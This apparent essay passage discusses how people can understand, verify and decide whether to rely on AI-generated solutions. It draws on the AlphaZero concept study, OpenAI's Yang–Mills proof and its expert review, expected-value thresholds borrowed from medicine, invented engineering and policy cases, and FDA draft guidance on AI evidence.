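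AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists for positions on the line of play that AlphaZero chose with those for lines it considered and rejected. They treated a pattern in the numbers that consistently separated the two groups as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested it was new to people. The concept also had to be teachable, so they trained an earlier, weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions.

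Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts without help, studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred moves, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation, so whatever they learned came from examples.

The study had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers also chose concepts that another program could learn, so the study is not evidence that people can learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. It does show that we can test whether someone has understood a machine's idea by seeing if they can use it on a new puzzle. Asking them only whether an explanation makes sense can lead them to overrate their understanding.

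An engineer could do the same with an unfamiliar design. After reading the explanation of the twisted fan blades, they could predict how the fan will perform at speeds the explanation does not mention, then measure its performance. If their predictions are no better than before they read the explanation, they probably learned little from it, however satisfying it was to read.

### The Yang–Mills proof

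Experts can check a result thoroughly by reading it if the work is short enough. In early 2026 the physicists Alfredo Guevara, Andrew Strominger and David Skinner spent a week breaking down a result from ChatGPT and checking it by hand, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Few results from the following autumn were as easy to check.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this theory to describe forces between particles, and it predicts the results of experiments extremely well. But nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions without approximations. Solving the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory requires showing this and also proving the "mass gap", meaning that the theory has no massless particles. OpenAI's proof does not address the mass gap.

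According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model finished a written proof on 9 September, and a Lean version was complete on 16 October. The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code was about a million lines. OpenAI gave both to a committee of five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement in Lean matched the usual ones, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written account. They did not try to read every page. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They added that they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental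 physics is trustworthy* reports.

This was a sensible way to use experts, because Lean could check a million lines of logic, but only people who knew the physics could judge whether the theorem was about Yang–Mills theory. They found a problem. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues explained that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish the connection to Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

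Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks OpenAI still overstated the result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem, which excludes a form of "weak existence" unless the proof also proves further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved only this weak form.

A proof can show that a limit exists without showing what it is like. To construct the theory, mathematicians approximate space and time with finer and finer grids. If the approximations stay within fixed bounds, a general theorem guarantees that some sequence of them approaches a limit. But the theorem may not show whether there is only one limit or what properties it has. For example, the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 stays between 0 and 1, and taking every other term gives a limit, but that limit is 0 or 1 depending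 on where one starts.

Woit repeated the objection after the committee had described its stronger tests. The committee accepted the proof, and one of its members, Jaffe, had helped write the rule that Woit quotes. Woit and the committee disagree about how to describe the theorem, so running Lean again cannot settle the dispute. Someone who wants to use the result should check which properties of the limit the theorem includes.

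The committee also concluded that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told the publication that if there had been "ten Balabans", people would have finished the work by the 1990s. Proper credit is fair to Balaban. It also shows readers which ideas specialists have had decades to examine, and gives them an easier place to start than the first of the proof's 1,147 pages. Scientific American reported the same fault in a nearly 250-page OpenAI paper. Experts who read it in detail found that two of its most exciting results used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them.

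OpenAI asked outside groups of experts to explain its October results in computer science and physics and to credit the people whose ideas its models had used, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The Yang–Mills committee kept the written proof private while it worked. Woit objected that this let OpenAI's claims go unchallenged for a month. The committee replied that its review had found real problems before release, but on 25 November it published everything else it had, marking each item as unassessed.

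Within hours of the Lean code's release, several groups had used AI agents to write their own explanations of the code without waiting for the written proof, according to Woit. These explanations may help people understand the proof sooner, but readers still have to compare them with the code.

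## Deciding how far to rely on a solution

After checking and testing a solution and weighing its record and explanation, the recipient still has to decide whether to use it. The decision depends on how likely the solution is to be right and on what they stand to gain or lose.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the solution is right. Let G be what the user gains by relying on it if it is right, and L what they lose if it is wrong, both compared with what they would do otherwise. Relying on the solution then brings an average gain of:

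pG − (1 − p)L

Refusing it brings zero, so relying is better on average when:

p > L / (G + L)

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is five times the gain, the threshold is 83%.

Suppose a machine designs an unusual steel joint, and the evidence suggests a 90% chance that it will hold for as long as needed. A builder could first try it in a short test span in an empty yard. If the joint holds, the builder learns something worth £20,000, and if it fails, the builder loses £5,000 of steel and labour. The test is worthwhile if the chance of holding is above 20%, so the builder has good reason to run it. In a road bridge, the same joint would save £300,000, but a collapse would cost at least £60 million. The chance of holding would have to be at least 99.5% to justify using the joint there, and 90% is far too low.

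Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced as 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting toxic chemotherapy.

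People who find it hard to put a number on L can work backwards from the probability at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (80 ÷ 20). In the same way, a manager who insists on 95% certainty before adopting new software treats a failure as 19 times as bad as a success is good. If that seems far too high, the manager should accept a lower probability.

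It is easy to count the same risk twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The builder would make a similar mistake by setting L to the average loss across all bridges with the new joint, including the sound ones, instead of the loss when the joint fails. That average already reflects the chance of failure, so multiplying it by 1 − p would make the joint look too safe.

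### When another check is worth its cost

Suppose the user would rely on the solution now, but could first run a check that costs c. The check catches a share d of wrong solutions and mistakenly rejects a share r of right ones, and the user will drop the solution if it fails. On average, the check saves (1 − p)dL by catching wrong solutions and forgoes prG by rejecting right ones. It therefore pays when:

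(1 − p)dL > prG + c

If p = 0.9, G = 10, L = 50, d = 0.8, r = 0.05 and c = 1, the check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 and loses an average of 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. Subtracting the cost of the check leaves the user 2.55 better off. Relying on the solution without the check would bring 4 on average, and relying on it only if it passes would bring 6.55 after that cost.

A check can also make it worthwhile to use a solution that the user would otherwise reject. With these figures the threshold is 83%, so a solution with a 60% chance of being right is not worth using unchecked. Using it only if it passes the check yields 0.7 on average. The check is worth running when the chance that the solution is right is between about 56% and 96%. Below that range, the solution is too doubtful to use even if it passes. Above it, the check prevents too little loss to justify running it.

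Doctors calculate a similar range for diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a South African study of decisions doctors made about imaginary patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. The study used these decisions to work out the doctors' threshold, which is the probability of tuberculosis above which they would treat a patient if no test were available. For stable hospital patients, the threshold was about 80%, and a test was useful between 8% and 97%. For unstable patients, the threshold was 3.4%, and a test was useful only between 0.08% and 23%. By these figures, an unstable patient with a 30% chance of tuberculosis should get treatment immediately, because even a negative test would not justify withholding it.

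Here d has to be the share of wrong solutions that a new check catches among those that earlier checks missed. If an AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as an earlier reviewer, its d could be close to zero. In the example, an AI reviewer that catches 25% of the remaining wrong solutions and rejects 4% of right ones would save 1.25 and forgo 0.36. The net gain of 0.89 makes it worth using at a cost of 0.1 but not at 1.

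The economist Christian Catalini and two colleagues argue that people's capacity to check AI output is scarce (reported in Murray, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*). The cost c should therefore include the value of whatever else the checker could have done with the time. A specialist who spends a week raising one solution's probability of being correct from 97% to 98% might have done more good by checking another at 70%.

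### Relying on a solution in part

Users can often depend less on a solution by keeping a fallback. Suppose the old system in the example can take over after a failure, which cuts the loss from 50 to 5. After subtracting 1 for keeping the old system running, the average gain from using the solution unchecked rises from 4 to 7.5. A fallback works only if someone notices the failure in time and the fallback does not fail for the same reason. Taking reversible steps also reduces the loss. For example, a city can test a new traffic plan with paint and cones before it moves any kerbs.

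A small-scale trial is useful because of what the user learns from it, so it is pointless if nobody measures the outcome. Reducing the scale doesn't by itself justify using a solution. If the gain and the loss both shrink to a hundredth, the solution still needs the same chance of being right to be worth using. With G = 10 and L = 50, a solution with a 70% chance of being right loses 8 on average at full scale and 0.08 in a trial at 1% of that scale. But if the trial exposes 80% of wrong solutions and rejects no right ones, and the user extends the solution to the other 99% only if the trial succeeds, the average result is a gain of about 3.9.

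People can also use a result conditionally, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century before anyone proved it. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x × log x. His theorem would have remained valid even if the hypothesis had turned out to be false. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, which depended on a more general form of the hypothesis, and users knew what they were assuming. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a fast test that did not need the assumption. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has now removed the condition from von Koch's theorem.

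Anyone who builds on a machine's unconfirmed result can use it conditionally by recording everything that depends on it. For example, anyone who had used the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October would have needed to find the affected parts of their own work. Conditional use suits theorems and plans better than physical structures, because recording an assumption does not keep a bridge from collapsing if the assumption is wrong.

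### The cost of refusing good solutions

Most of the precautions so far are meant to prevent people from accepting a wrong solution, but rejecting a right one can do just as much harm. De Rooij and colleagues found that doctors typically say they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment is around 2% to 3%.

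A threshold of 3% means that leaving a case untreated is about 32 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% chance of tuberculosis. Treating everyone would mean about 90 unnecessary treatments, but treating nobody would leave about 10 cases untreated, which is more than three times as harmful by that measure.

De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the workers gave from intuition. But in a larger study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including cost and regret slightly lowered the threshold. The calculations may omit real burdens, such as the pressure on crowded clinics, so doctors' higher figures are not simply mistakes.

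The harm from rejecting a solution is also harder to see. If a strange design fails, investigators can trace the accident to it, but nobody can identify the accidents that a rejected design would have prevented. A user can partly correct for this by keeping a list of rejected solutions and checking how they worked for anyone who used them.

### When the probability is a guess

An objection to all these formulas is that nobody knows the probability that an unprecedented solution is right. There may be no base rate for similar solutions, and a figure such as 90% can make a guess look like a measurement.

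A user can often decide without knowing the exact probability that a solution is correct. Suppose the evidence supports only a range from 70% to 95%, again with G = 10 and L = 50. Relying on the solution unchecked would bring an average loss of 8 at the bottom of the range and an average gain of 7 at the top. Using the check described earlier would bring an average gain of about 2.7 at the bottom and 7.5 at the top. Throughout the range, checking first is better than either refusing the solution or relying on it unchecked, so the user does not need a more precise estimate.

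If no option is best across the whole range, the user can compare worst cases. Without a check, the worst average result of relying is a loss of 8, while refusing brings zero, so a cautious user refuses. This makes sense when the user could not recover from a loss. Applied to every decision, the same rule would lead people to refuse almost anything unfamiliar, because the bottom of the range is usually low for a solution without precedent. Someone who makes many small decisions can use the middle of the range instead, since gains on some will offset losses on others.

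The range is a judgement too, and people may make it too narrow. It should include any failure rate that the evidence has not ruled out. For example, if 300 checks find no failures, it should still include rates of up to about 1%. If the range then runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, people cannot use the formulas to justify relying on the solution, but they can still use them to decide whether a test would be worthwhile.

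### Three invented cases

A payments company is considering a machine-found algorithm that groups transactions into batches. It comes with a Lean proof that every transaction ends up in exactly one batch. The engineers dislike the code because none of them can follow it, but cannot point to an error. The reported 40% saving in computing time is probably too high, because the search picked the fastest of two million programs. On the company's own data, the saving is 25%. An engineer who has not seen the algorithm writes the specification, and two separate kernels accept the proof. The main remaining risk is something the specification leaves out, such as duplicate records after a network fault.

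The algorithm would save £300,000, and a serious failure would cost £6 million. The company's whole probability range is above the threshold, so it could switch immediately. But it can also spend £10,000 to run both algorithms side by side for a month, acting only on the old one's output. If this test catches 80% of the remaining faults, it prevents an average loss of £24,000 even at the top of the range, where a fault is least likely.

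In the second case, a rural internet provider is deciding whether to fit 4,000 masts with an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip. The antenna scored best in a search of 50,000 simulated shapes, so the provider ignores that score and tests the antenna again with different software and in a laboratory. It then fits the antenna to 60 masts chosen at random and compares them with 60 others for a year. The new antennas carry 12% more data and none fails, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 5% a year. Nobody can explain why the shape works, so engineers also test it when coated in ice, beside metal railings and in extreme heat.

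For a single mast, the provider would gain £600 if the antenna works for ten years and lose £1,400 if it does not, so the threshold is 70%. But if all 4,000 antennas shared a fault and failed in the same winter, the provider would run out of repair crews, and the loss might reach £6,000 per mast. That would raise the threshold to 91%, which is inside the provider's probability range. The provider decides to start with 400 masts in different places and to keep the old antennas.

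In the third case, a council with 200 primary schools receives a plan to delay formal reading lessons by two years and spend the time on spoken language. A model selected the plan from 100,000 possibilities using old data, and predicts better exam results at 16. No school has tried this combination. Two AI reviewers approve of the plan, but they may share the model's assumptions, and the explanation for the plan is plausible but untested. The council considers the possible harm to be twice as large as the possible benefit, which gives a threshold of 67%. Some parents may think the harm to their children would be much worse.

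The council could try the plan in 20 schools whose parents agree, with tutoring for pupils who fall behind. Suppose each school that uses the plan gains 10 if it works and loses 20 if it doesn't, but the trial schools lose only 5 because of the tutoring. Suppose the trial would also lead the other 180 schools to adopt a good plan 70% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. If the plan has a 20% chance of working, the trial brings an average total gain of 68. At 60%, the gain is 764. But if the trial would lead the other schools to adopt a bad plan 10% of the time, it brings an average total loss of 76 when the plan has a 20% chance of working. The council should therefore go ahead only if the trial is large enough that it would rarely lead other schools to adopt a bad plan.

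| Case | Probability that it works | Threshold | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batching algorithm | 97% to 99.5% | 95% | Switch after a month of running both | The new algorithm gets a batch wrong, or an updated proof checker rejects the proof |
| Antenna | 80% to 95% | 70% for one mast, 91% for all at once | Fit 400 and wait two winters | More than eight fail in a year, or they perform worse than ordinary antennas in ice |
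| Reading plan | 20% to 60% | 67% | Do not adopt it; run a trial if it can be large enough | Pupils in the trial are ahead at 11 and still ahead at 16 |

### How the US drug regulator judges AI evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how far to rely on evidence that companies produce with AI about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, its drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a seven-step method for judging such evidence. Henderson notes in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the document is not binding and was still a draft in 2026.

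A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the AI model. It then rates the "model risk", which combines how much the decision depends on the model with how bad a wrong decision would be. Higher risk requires stricter checks. The company plans these checks, carries them out and reports the results. The last step is to decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

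In one of FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because the decision depends only on the model and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model inspects images of vials to check that they contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could still be serious, but FDA rates the risk as medium because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. The sample is likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 50 has only about a 5% chance of including an underfilled vial.

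How bad a wrong decision would be corresponds to L in the basic rule. The rule has no direct equivalent for how much the decision depends on the model, because p already combines all the evidence. Knowing how much it depends on the model still helps to show where more checking would be useful, since an error in an output that carries little weight will seldom change the decision. FDA's risk rating leaves out G, so it cannot show when refusing a model would do more harm than using it. FDA weighs benefits against risks separately when it assesses the drug itself.

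FDA lists five options for a company whose evidence for a model is too weak. The company can add other kinds of evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls that limit the harm, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the proposed use. Several of these options let the company rely partly on the model.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty when approving a device in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring good devices to patients sooner, but it protects patients only if monitoring detects harm quickly and the device is easy to withdraw. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists "shadow deployment"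 among the possible kinds of evidence. The payments company used the same idea when it ran two algorithms side by side for a month.

FDA has already acted against a company that relied on AI without adequate checks. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When inspectors found gaps, company representatives reportedly said they had not known about the requirements because the AI had not flagged them (Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts*). The future of FDA's own AI policy is less clear. Its commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left, though the acting commissioner says AI remains a priority, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

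The draft method does not cover drug discovery, where a wide search is most likely to find a molecule that no chemist would have tried. A company that wants to sell such a molecule as a medicine still has to show that it is safe and effective, as it would for a drug that people designed.
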